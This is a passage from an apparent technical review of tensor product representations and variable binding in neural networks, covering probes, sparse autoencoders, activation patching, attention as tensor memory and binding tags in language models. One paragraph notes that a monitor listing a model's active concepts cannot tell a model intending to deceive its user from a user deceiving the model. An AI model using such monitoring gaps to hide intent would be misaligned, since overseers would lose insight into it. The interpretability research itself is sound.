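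The probes use three directions for each square (mine, yours and empty), which makes 64 × 3 = 192. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. They treated squares as roles and the three states as fillers. Their TPR probe uses a matrix M to turn the hidden state h into a small binding matrix B, and then scores each combination of square s and state c:

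score(s, c) = r<sub>s</sub> · B f<sub>c</sub>

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 52 numbers for each of the 64 squares and two for each of the three states. Each hidden state has 512 numbers, so the probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 adjustable numbers. The linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304.

Multiplying r<sub>s</sub> ⊗ f<sub>c</sub> by the transpose of M converts the TPR probe into linear probes, which point in almost the same directions as separately trained ones. The match is nearly perfect with 64 numbers per square, but any set of 64 three-way linear probes can be rewritten as a TPR probe of that size. Each square can have a role vector with a single 1, which selects a row of B that no other square uses. Two numbers in that row are enough for three states, because only the differences between the three scores affect the prediction. With fewer than 64 numbers,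 the role vectors can't all be independent and the squares have to share directions, so only this compressed version could provide evidence of common structure.

The redundancy in the three scores also accounts for most of the apparent saving:

| Probe | Directions it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, three per square | 192 | 98,304 |
| Linear, two per square | 128 | 65,536 |
| TPR, 64 numbers per square | 128 | 69,638 |
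| TPR, 52 numbers per square | 104 | 56,582 |

Against linear probes without the redundant third direction, the compressed TPR probe saves 14%, not 42%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression would have worked as well. They used a standard low-rank approximation to shrink the linear probes to about as many parameters as the TPR probe, and accuracy dropped to 85%. Reaching 99% took about 50% more parameters. However, the approximation only keeps the weights as close as possible to those of the original probes, while the TPR probe learned directly from the boards. A low-rank probe trained the same way might have done better than 85%.

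Two control experiments show that the compressed probe's accuracy is not enough either. In one, the researchers gave each combination of square and state its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. In the other, they trained the probe on boards with random contents. TPR probes reached 99% in both cases, although the random vectors have no parts in common. This is possible because M maps from the hidden state, the reverse of the matrix in DISCOVER, and a matrix can map independent directions to whatever vectors the probe needs, including ones close to a TPR. The TPR structure may therefore be in the probe and not in the network.

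The square vectors are better evidence. For the real network, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the role vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a much larger share than in either control. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% with random codes for real boards and 3% with random boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the patterns of the game, but over half of the 54% seems to come from the network.

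The researchers also edited the hidden states. To change a square from the opponent's disc to the player's own, they swapped one product in B for another, converted the difference into a change of the hidden state and applied it at every layer. Across 1,000 positions, the predicted legal moves changed to those for the edited board with almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once, which shows that the network uses this information. But edits with ordinary linear probes worked just as well, so the result doesn't favour shared parts over separate directions. The researchers also tried many strengths for every edit, which made success easier. They claim only that the network's directions can be factored into shared parts, not that the network itself represents the board as a TPR.

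### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy asked whether the idea that hidden states are TPRs explains why several common interpretation methods work. They fitted one formula to each set of hidden states, then used it to calculate what each method normally has to measure or learn. They worked with the recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and with 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 nouns and five verbs.

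**Additive analogies** are equations between differences of vectors. The best-known example, from 2013, is that "king" minus "queen" is approximately "man" minus "woman". For number sequences, the TPR formula implies equations such as

(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) = (2 5 7)

With r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub> for the positions, the left side is

(f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>7</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub>)
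− (f<sub>3</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>0</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub>)
+ (f<sub>3</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>5</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>0</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub>)

The 3 in first position, the 0 in third position and the 1 in second position each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This leaves f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>5</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>7</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub>, the TPR of 2 5 7. In the trained networks, the correct sequence was the closest match for 99.2% of such analogies. Analogies between single words are much less reliable. Lee, Canby and colleagues note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and less than 30% in a larger one.

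The formula also gives the last two terms of the analogy as W((f<sub>5</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>) ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>), so one can add this vector to the hidden state for 2 1 7 without running the network on the other two sequences. This was at least as accurate as using the measured terms, for both sentences and numbers.

**Linear probes** are normally trained on labelled examples. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated probes that undo W and the offset as far as possible to recover the TPR, unbind the role in question, and compare the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so a single matrix can perform them. The table shows how often each kind of probe identified the right number or word.

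| Network and item | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, reversing, first number | 100% | 99% |
| GRU, reversing, sixth number | 100% | 100% |
| GRU, reversing, first number | 59% | 57% |
| LSTM (another recurrent network), reversing, first number | 66% | 76% |
| LSTM, copying, fifth number | 85% | 72% |
| ModernBERT (embedding model), subject | 99% | 90% |
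| EmbeddingGemma (embedding model), subject | 100% | 100% |

The calculated probes are usually slightly worse, but they tend to do poorly in the same places. The GRU's hidden state contains the first number, because its decoder reverses every sequence correctly, so linear probes apparently can't extract everything that the nonlinear decoder can. The calculated probes for different roles also use the same filler vectors, so fitting the formula once gives a probe for every role.

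**Sparse autoencoders** are networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers use them to find directions without labeled data. Zhang and McCoy calculated an autoencoder with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". They scored each feature by how often it was more active for a sentence with its pair than for one without it, so chance is 50%.

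| Model | Variance explained by the TPR | Variance rebuilt by the calculated autoencoder | Quality, trained without labels | Quality, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 94% | 93% | 73% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92% | 97% | 93% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90% | 92% | 81% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 99% | 94% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

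The comparison of quality is unfair because the formula was given the correct pairs to learn from. Autoencoders trained with labels scored between 97% and 100%. For the three language models at the bottom, the autoencoder rebuilds far more of the hidden state than the formula it comes from can explain. This is possible because the autoencoder takes the hidden state itself as input and gives each feature a continuous strength, whereas the formula's only input is which words are present. The autoencoder's success shows that most of the variation lies along the fitted directions, but not that a TPR predicts that variation.

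**Activation patching** copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Zhang and McCoy compared its calculated and real effects at every layer and at 14 token positions, and found that they correlated at above 0.999.

Patching works only at the subject in the early layers and at the last token in the later ones. In most places, both methods give a result near zero. A correlation over so many inactive places is weak evidence about the size of the effect. If real patches had an effect of 1 in a tenth of the places, calculated patches had an effect of 0.5 in the same places, and neither had any effect elsewhere, the correlation would be perfect.

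The average difference between the two methods is more informative than the correlation. It was 0.0005 for Qwen3-8B, 0.0010 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.0014 for GPT-OSS-20B, on a scale where 1 is a complete change of answer. Even if patching mattered in only one place out of 20 and the methods disagreed only there, they would differ by less than 0.03 on average in those places. So the methods agree where patching works, even though the inactive places inflate the correlation. But the published curves are averages over many sentences, so errors in individual sentences may have cancelled out.

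### Which of these results need shared parts?

A separate direction for each filler-role pair could explain most of this. In the number analogy, f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> cancels as a unit, and an unrelated vector for "1 in second position" would cancel too. The autoencoder has one feature per pair, and a calculated patch replaces one pair with another in the same role. All three require only that the hidden state be a sum of pair vectors, however the network makes those vectors.

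Only the probes use the filler vectors across roles, and even they don't settle whether networks compose pairs from shared parts. For the sentences, each filler vector had at least 128 numbers to represent 82 words, and each role vector had four numbers to represent three roles. Vectors of this size leave enough room to give every pair an unrelated direction. The tests with withheld pairs in the previous section therefore remain the main evidence that networks compose pairs from shared parts. The derivations do show that a single fitted formula accounts for results that researchers had obtained with four separate methods.

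### Querying a model with vector symbols

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a language model's hidden states into a VSA, which they could then query. Their code uses random vectors of 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1, and binds two vectors by multiplying them number by number. To make the network's target for "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", it binds Denmark with krone and Mexico with peso, adds the two results, and keeps only the sign of each number.

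The language model receives everything except the last word. The researchers compress the final token's hidden states from the upper half of the layers into one vector, and the trained network translates it. Multiplying the translation by the vector for Mexico should give a noisy version of the vector for peso. They look up this noisy vector among 2,996 concepts.

Across six language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 Scout, the probe found the missing word 83% of the time on average. Sparse autoencoders found it among their ten most active features 46% of the time. The results depended heavily on the kind of analogy. For two of the models, the probe failed to find any concept in 1% of analogies about word endings and 90% of those about arithmetic.

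The models themselves completed the analogies less than half the time. The best one gave the right word as its first choice 48% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout, which often predicted a space instead, did so 8% of the time. The probe may have detected answers that the models did not output, but it may also have supplied them itself. It has between 55 and 71 million weights, and its training examples contained the same pairs as the test, worded differently. It could have learned to add "peso" whenever it detected "Mexico" and an analogy about currencies.

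Bronzini and colleagues ran two controls, one with scrambled hidden states and one with unrelated concepts. These confirm that the probe reads something from the model, but don't rule out this possibility. Their main method also can't test whether the model uses the bindings, because it translates in only one direction. So the probe shows that a VSA is a convenient way to query several related concepts at once. It is much weaker evidence that the models use such a code, because the researchers chose the code and trained the probe to produce it.

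### What would change in practice

A list of the concepts in a hidden state can leave out who does what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that such a list looks the same whether a model intends to deceive its user or the user intends to deceive the model, although only the first should alarm someone who monitors the model. They tested a recent method that describes a hidden state by the directions of individual words. In three language models, a linear probe with access to the full hidden state at the end of a sentence could identify which of two people had acted on the other with about 98% accuracy. Its accuracy was between 57% and 59% when it used only the part of the state that lies along the 16 most active word directions, which was no better than using a random part of the same size.

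Those word directions are sometimes relevant to roles. Removing the ten most active ones at the word itself lowered one model's accuracy from 99% to 74% on questions about who did what. But a monitor that only lists the active words would still describe both kinds of deception the same way.

The TPR formula also suggests a better way to look for roles. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse in a sentence changes its vector by

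W((f<sub>doctor</sub> − f<sub>nurse</sub>) ⊗ (r<sub>agent</sub> − r<sub>patient</sub>))

This direction depends on the two words as well as on the roles, so a linear probe that has learned it should be useless for a different pair, such as a driver and a passenger. When Dawlah and colleagues tested their probes on new pairs of people, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute the below-chance result to the way they set up the test. The formula suggests unbinding the agent first and then identifying the word, so that the same unbinding vector works for every pair of people.

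To look for the same kind of structure in a large catalogue of features, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest checking whether a single matrix turns many features into their apparent duplicates. If it does, researchers can reduce the catalogue to a list of concepts and a few matrices, and calculate the direction for a combination that was too rare to find.

This account might also make steering more reliable. Suppose that each token's vector contains its own content plus a copy of the previous token's, transformed by a matrix A, and that v is a direction for toxic language. If a toxic text ends in a harmless word, a probe trained on that word's vector will find the copy, Av, which predicts toxic text well. But the model may rely more on v itself when it chooses the next word, in which case removing Av would have little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this could be why the best direction for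 predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it.

All of this requires knowing what to look for. Lee and colleagues knew the squares of the board, Zhang and McCoy used a single sentence pattern, and Bronzini and colleagues had to list every concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, which is a good reason to keep using one on ordinary text, where nobody knows all the roles. ROLE, the network that learns a role scheme, removes part of the need to know the roles in advance, but the largest model it has been used to explain is far smaller than a modern language model.

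## How could a transformer build and read such bindings?

Standard transformers contain no tensor product operation. DISCOVER shows that a formula with tensor products can reproduce many of their hidden states, but McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to vectors the network had already computed, and a good fit doesn't show how the network computed them. Attention is the obvious place to look for the mechanism because it multiplies activations by other activations, as binding requires, while ordinary units only add up weighted inputs.

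### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. The query determines which tokens this token receives information from. The key determines which tokens receive information from it, and the value is the information they receive. To update a token with query q, the head takes the inner product of q with the key k<sub>j</sub> of every token it can draw on. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Apart from a scaling constant, the output is

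y = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, with a<sub>j</sub> = exp(k<sub>j</sub> · q) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(k<sub>i</sub> · q)

where v<sub>j</sub> is the value of token j. A further matrix transforms y, and the layer adds the result to the token's hidden state.

### Attention without softmax is a tensor product memory

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out what happens if the softmax is left out. Each value is then simply multiplied by its score, and the query can be moved outside the sum:

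y = Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>j</sub> (k<sub>j</sub> · q) = (Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>j</sub> ⊗ k<sub>j</sub>) q

The part in brackets is a TPR with the values as fillers and the keys as roles. Multiplying it by the query is unbinding.

Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and that earlier layers have given the token "pie" a key that stands for Ann and the token "jam" a key that stands for Pete. Let the keys be (1, 0) for Ann and (0.6, 0.8) for Pete, and let the values be (1, 0) for pie and (0, 1) for jam. The memory is then

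```
pie ⊗ Ann  +  jam ⊗ Pete  =  [ 1  0 ]  +  [ 0    0   ]  =  [ 1    0   ]
                             [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.6  0.8 ]     [ 0.6  0.8 ]
```

This is the matrix for the string AB in the earlier two-letter example. The query (1, 0) returns (1, 0.6), which is pie plus some leakage from jam. The query (1, −0.75) returns exactly pie. A transformer computes queries and keys with different matrices, so training could in principle find a query matrix that produces the exact unbinding vectors for a fixed set of independent keys.

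The idea of such a memory is older than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber designed pairs of networks in which one network changes the other's weights by adding products of vectors to them. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of this work, describes the simplest version as a learnable form of TPR.

Linear transformers, which replace the softmax with a function that allows the same rearrangement, have the capacity limit of a TPR. At most d keys of length d can be orthogonal, so a text with more than d different keys causes interference. Schlag and colleagues therefore had the network look up the value v̄ that the memory currently returns for a key, and add β(v − v̄) ⊗ k instead of v ⊗ k. The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If Ann loves jam later in the text, a β of 1 makes her key return exactly (0, 1), even though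 the keys overlap.

### What the softmax changes

With softmax, the weight of each token depends on the scores of all the others, so the key-value pairs can't be combined into one matrix in advance. An ordinary transformer stores each pair separately, so the pairs don't have to share space, but its memory grows with the text.

The softmax also reduces leakage. In the example, the query (1, 0) has scores of 1 and 0.6, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so there is no improvement yet. But a query ten times as long has scores of 10 and 6, which become weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Without softmax, the longer query would return (10, 6), with the same proportion of jam as before. A network with softmax can therefore retrieve an item almost exactly from overlapping keys, without special unbinding vectors. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*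 (2025) describes this sharpening as crucial for precise retrieval.

### From attention to a hidden state

The bindings described so far are in the memory that attention reads from, but McCoy and colleagues found TPRs in hidden states. A single head adds only a weighted average of values to a hidden state, but simple algebra shows that the several heads in a layer can together build a TPR there.

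Let x<sub>j</sub> be the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and let M<sub>h</sub> be the matrix that head h applies to everything it copies (its value matrix combined with its output matrix). If head h gives token j the weight a<sub>hj</sub>, the layer adds the sum of all the vectors a<sub>hj</sub>M<sub>h</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. Now collect the weights that token j receives from the different heads into a vector, a<sub>j</sub> = (a<sub>1j</sub>, a<sub>2j</sub>, …). The same sum becomes

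W(Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub> ⊗ a<sub>j</sub>)

where W consists of the matrices M<sub>h</sub> side by side. This is a linearly transformed TPR. The fillers are the tokens' vectors, and each token's role is its list of attention weights.

Take the period after "cats chase dogs", and suppose that two heads there divide their attention like this:

| | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
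| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The role of "cats" is (0.9, 0.2) and the role of "dogs" is (0.1, 0.8). These are linearly independent, so the period's vector can encode which animal has which role. A third head could add the verb. If both heads attended equally to all three words, every role would be (1/3, 1/3), and the period's vector would encode only a bag of words.

The algebra shows that a transformer needs no additional components to put a TPR into a hidden state. But it holds for any attention layer, even an untrained one, so it doesn't explain the fits by itself. The roles are useful only if the attention weights depend on a word's place in the structure and not on which word it is. A layer also can't supply more independent roles than it has heads, and the nonlinear steps between attention layers could disrupt the TPR.

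In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) interpret attention in a similar way. They propose that the query, key and value matrices unbind parts of the hidden states, the softmax selects among them, and the output matrix binds the result again so that its source can be recovered in later layers. They found that the word vectors and the columns of the attention matrices in the smallest GPT-2 are nearly orthogonal, as this interpretation requires, but large random matrices also have this property.

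They also tried to describe the input weights of individual neurons as plain sums of word vectors. For more than 80% of the neurons in the first layer, they found a sum whose cosine similarity with the real weights was at least 0.5. One sum consisted mostly of vectors for first names. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include vectors written by earlier layers, 30% to 50% of neurons reached a cosine similarity of 0.3.

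These figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word vectors of 768 numbers each. Even if they were random, the sum of the 40 closest to an arbitrary vector would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that vector. The sensible groupings of words are better evidence that the neurons respond to sums of concept vectors, but a neuron that responds to first names isn't necessarily reading a binding.

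### A transformer compiled from symbolic rules

Setting a transformer's weights by hand is another way to find out what it can do. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, did this for a task in which the network must infer a pattern from one example. If the example turns B C V D E into D E V B C, the network should turn F G V J K L into J K L V F G. It has to infer that V is a fixed separator, that the letters on either side fill two slots, and that the slots change places. The symbols are meaningless, so knowledge of English doesn't help.

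In the hand-built network, each token's vector stores variables and their values: the symbol, its position, the slot it belongs to, whether it comes first in that slot, and whether it is part of the example or the new problem. The vector is a TPR with the variables as roles and the values as fillers. Smolensky and colleagues built the network with a separate register for each variable, but their analysis also covers distributed codes.

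The program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. One compiler translates the rules into instructions for queries, keys and values, and another translates those instructions into weights, with one layer per rule. Queries and keys test the condition, and the value vector carries out the action.

For example, suppose the network has just produced J and must continue with K. Each token also has a copy of the variables of the token before it. In simplified form, the query at J specifies three values:

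- the previous symbol is J
- the previous symbol is in the new problem
- this symbol isn't the first in its slot

The key of K matches all three, so its inner product with the query is 3. The keys of G and L match only the last two, so their inner products with it are 2. The network accepts only a complete match, and the value vector from K's token writes K as the next symbol.

After L, the slot is finished and a different rule applies. It finds the same slot in the example's answer and looks up which slot comes next. Another rule then finds the contents of that next slot in the new problem. Because these rules compare slots without referring to any particular symbol, they still work when the symbols are new.

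Smolensky and colleagues also trained three small transformers on the task in the normal way, using about 280,000 examples. The table compares the hand-built network with the best of the three on each test.

| Test | Hand-built | Best trained |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like those in training | 100% | 99.97% |
| New symbols | 100% | 0.7% |
| Slots of seven symbols | 100% | 71% |
| Seven slots | 100% | 33% |

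The trained networks had seen the new symbols only in prompts that asked them to repeat a single symbol. What they learned evidently depends more on familiar symbols than the hand-written rules do. Large language models did better without any special training. In September 2024, GPT-4 completed 75 of 100 such patterns, more than any of the other eleven models tested.

As Smolensky and colleagues stress, the construction shows what a transformer can compute, not what it learns. It differs from a standard transformer in that its attention selects a single token instead of averaging, each variable returns to one definite value after every layer, and one rule has to look ahead in the text. The task also forbids any symbol from occurring twice in the same question or answer, since a second J would give the rule above two places to continue from. With these changes to the transformer, the framework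 can express any computation that a computer can perform, so the result extends beyond swapping letters. It also gives researchers definite mechanisms to look for in trained models.

### Tags in trained language models

A transformer has to learn its own method during training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, study this with artificial 17-line programs in which every line except the last sets a variable to a number or to another variable. If a program sets a to 7 and b to a, finding the value of b takes two lookups. They suggest that a transformer might learn to use its hidden states for such bindings even though no part of it is designed to handle symbols.

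Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, examined language models that had already learned to bind. A typical text placed Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, then asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each vector:

- at "Alice": Alice + s<sub>1</sub>
- at "France": France + t<sub>1</sub>
- at "Bob": Bob + s<sub>2</sub>
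- at "Thailand": Thailand + t<sub>2</sub>

People and countries have different tag vectors, but s<sub>1</sub> is paired with t<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> with t<sub>2</sub>. To say where Bob lives, the model finds the country whose tag is paired with Bob's.

If this is right, exchanging t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> should move Alice to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt estimated t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub> by averaging over 500 texts, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30b correctly answered 99% of the questions about the first person and 100% of those about the second, with a correction for its general preference for some answers. After the exchange, it got 0% and 3% right. Exchanging the people's tags instead gave 0% and 1%, and exchanging both pairs restored accuracy to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost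 no effect.

Tags from one task also work in another. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured on another task. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about favourite fruits, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. When the researchers changed the position information so that the two people in a text appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed, so the tags do not simply record where a word stands in the text.

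### Binding within a vector and across tokens

It may seem odd that addition is enough here, since the binding problem arises because addition loses track of what belongs together. If a single vector contained "cats" with a subject tag and "dogs" with an object tag, the sum would be

(cats + subject) + (dogs + object) = (dogs + subject) + (cats + object)

and the two sentences would again be indistinguishable. But a transformer has a separate vector for each token. France and t<sub>1</sub> belong together because they are in the same vector, and Thailand and t<sub>2</sub> are in another. In this respect the tokens act like registers, except that the number of them grows with the text.

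The multiplication happens when attention reads the tags. Suppose a head's keys contain the tags and its values contain the countries. Without softmax, its memory would be France ⊗ t<sub>1</sub> + Thailand ⊗ t<sub>2</sub>, a TPR with the tags as roles. Ordinary attention gets a similar result without forming this sum. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some heads compare tags this way, but they studied how models store the tags, not how models look them up.

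Adding a tag and multiplying by a role predict different changes to a single token's vector. If the model adds tags, moving a country from the first pair to the second changes its vector by t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>, whichever country it is. In a TPR, the change is W(f ⊗ (r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)), which can depend on the country's vector f. The success of one average difference for all countries therefore favours addition. This evidence isn't decisive, because vectors for different countries may have a large part in common, whose effect the average would capture.

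A good fit from DISCOVER can't show whether such vectors hold more than a word plus a tag either, because a linearly transformed TPR can reproduce that sum exactly. If every filler vector and every role vector has an extra number that is always 1, their tensor product contains a copy of each, and W can add the two copies and drop everything else. Plain addition fails only when several pairs share a vector, as in the bottleneck transformers and the period vectors of language models. For these, the substitution results are evidence of something more than tags.

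Feng and Steinhardt found a case of binding within one vector. They gave a model a list of options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They copied the hidden states of the last two tokens of each line from one version of the list to another that assigned the letters differently. These tokens were the same in both versions, but copying their hidden states was enough to change which letter the model linked to which option. Those hidden states must therefore have contained information about the letter as well as the option.

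### Retrieval by position and by content

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. They wanted to know what information a model uses to retrieve an answer, so they copied a hidden state from one text into another. For example, they might give a model these two texts:

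- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Altered: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They took the vector at the last token of the altered text, in the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the original. The new answer then depends on what the vector contains:

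| Mechanism | What the vector contains | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

A model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't contain any information about tea, because tea comes later in the sentence, but the model can follow a pointer back to Tim stored in the vector at "tea".

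A vector that produces "pie" might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, the researchers used an altered text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. When they copied the vector from the altered text into the model's run on the original, the model did not answer "cod", which makes sense if the vector pointed to a word that wasn't there. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

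The models used a mixture of all three mechanisms. Position was enough for pairs at the beginning or end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring positions. In the middle, the models relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

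Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula that scores each item in the list by adding a bell curve around the indicated position to two sharp peaks, one for the lexical mechanism and one for the reflexive. For one small model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that always chose the indicated position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. A bell curve alone scored about 0.76, so much of that failure came from putting all the probability on one position. The rest of the improvement required the other two mechanisms.

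The blurred positions fit with what Feng and Steinhardt found about tags. They could make new tags by adding and subtracting existing ones, but the model confused tags that were too close together. If the tags for neighbouring items in a long list overlap, the answer will mix in the wrong items, as happens when role vectors overlap.

The lexical mechanism shows why a model could use both binding across tokens and binding within a vector. To find "ale" from "Ann", attention needs some trace of Ann at the token "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that models do gather information about a whole group at its last member. A tag is enough to mark a word at its own token, but the vector at "ale" then contains both Ann and ale, so their roles have to be distinguished. A head that copies Ann's vector through its own matrix M would produce ale + M Ann, in which the matrix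 marks Ann's role. The GPT-OSS experiments are compatible with a model using both kinds of binding, because they suggest that a word's identity is mostly at its own token while information about structure is spread over many tokens.

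## What counts against the account?

A linearly transformed TPR can reproduce hidden states that contain tags, products and several other kinds of binding. The account therefore applies widely, but a good fit alone doesn't show which kind of binding a network uses.

### What a good fit leaves undecided

Most vector symbolic architectures are compressed TPRs, so a good TPR fit can't show which of them a network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that the network binds each filler to its role by multiplication and combines the pairs by addition, as these schemes all do.

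The roles are uncertain too. Bidirectional roles, for example, also fit a network that counts positions from only one end. Researchers would have to simplify the fitted scheme until its accuracy fell to find out which roles the network needs. McCoy and colleagues leave this to future work because they wanted to know whether any TPR fits.

If roles were specific enough, the hypothesis would rule nothing out. Suppose a letter's role were the whole rest of its list, so that Q in Q M Z had the role "before M Z". No two lists would then share a filler-role pair, and with large enough vectors a tensor product representation could match any hidden states, so the hypothesis can be wrong only once someone has specified the roles.

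With left-to-right positions, it requires the hidden states for four lists to satisfy the equation introduced earlier:

(Q M Z) − (Q S) + (V S) = (V M Z)

The equation fails if Q's contribution depends on the letters around it or on the length of the list. With right-to-left roles, Q is third from the end in the first list and second from the end in the next, so it doesn't cancel. The two sides then differ by

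W((f<sub>Q</sub> − f<sub>V</sub>) ⊗ (r<sub>third from end</sub> − r<sub>second from end</sub>))

The equation can distinguish between two role schemes that a bidirectional fit would treat as the same. Bidirectional roles require such equations to hold only among lists of the same length.

Any TPR with positional roles has very little freedom in how it can represent lists. The vectors for one six-letter list and the 150 lists that differ from it in a single letter determine the vectors for all 309 million six-letter lists. If the letters influenced one another's contributions in a network, the vectors determined this way would not match the network's actual vectors for almost any other list.

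A code with an unrelated vector for every pair would obey these equations too, so only the tests with withheld pairs count against it.

### Codes that mark position by size

Some networks seem to store the order of a sequence without giving each position its own directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They concluded that the smallest networks mark a symbol's position by the size of its vector.

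Suppose that A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first letter by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. Then

- A B B = (1, 0.11)
- A B A = (1.01, 0.1)
- B A B = (0.1, 1.01)

Each position has its own decimal place. To read A B B, the decoder first outputs the strongest letter, A. It receives this output as its next input, so it can subtract A at full size, which leaves (0, 0.11). B is now the strongest letter, so the decoder outputs B and subtracts 0.1 × B. This leaves (0, 0.01), so the last letter is also B. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onion representations because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

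They compared three ways of editing the final hidden state. The first looks for a separate set of directions for each position and copies their contents from another sequence. The second does the same for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new one's, both rescaled for the position. The table shows how often the decoder then produced exactly the intended sequence.

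| Numbers in the hidden state | Directions for each position | Directions for each neighbouring pair | Rescaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The third method works at every size, so its success alone can't show which code a network uses. The argument that the small networks use onions depends on the failure of the other two methods and on the behavior of the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. In a network with 64 numbers in its hidden state, all the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence. This would shrink each symbol more than the last. In the largest network, different gates shut sharply at different times.

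Zhang and McCoy reply that TPRs cover this case. They cite their own GRUs and LSTMs, where linear probes could not fully recover the sequence even though the fitted formula had nearly perfect substitution accuracy.

They are right about how such a code is built. The example is a TPR whose role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and it satisfies the equation for Q M Z. The edit that worked for Csordás and colleagues is constituent surgery with number-by-number multiplication as the binding operation.

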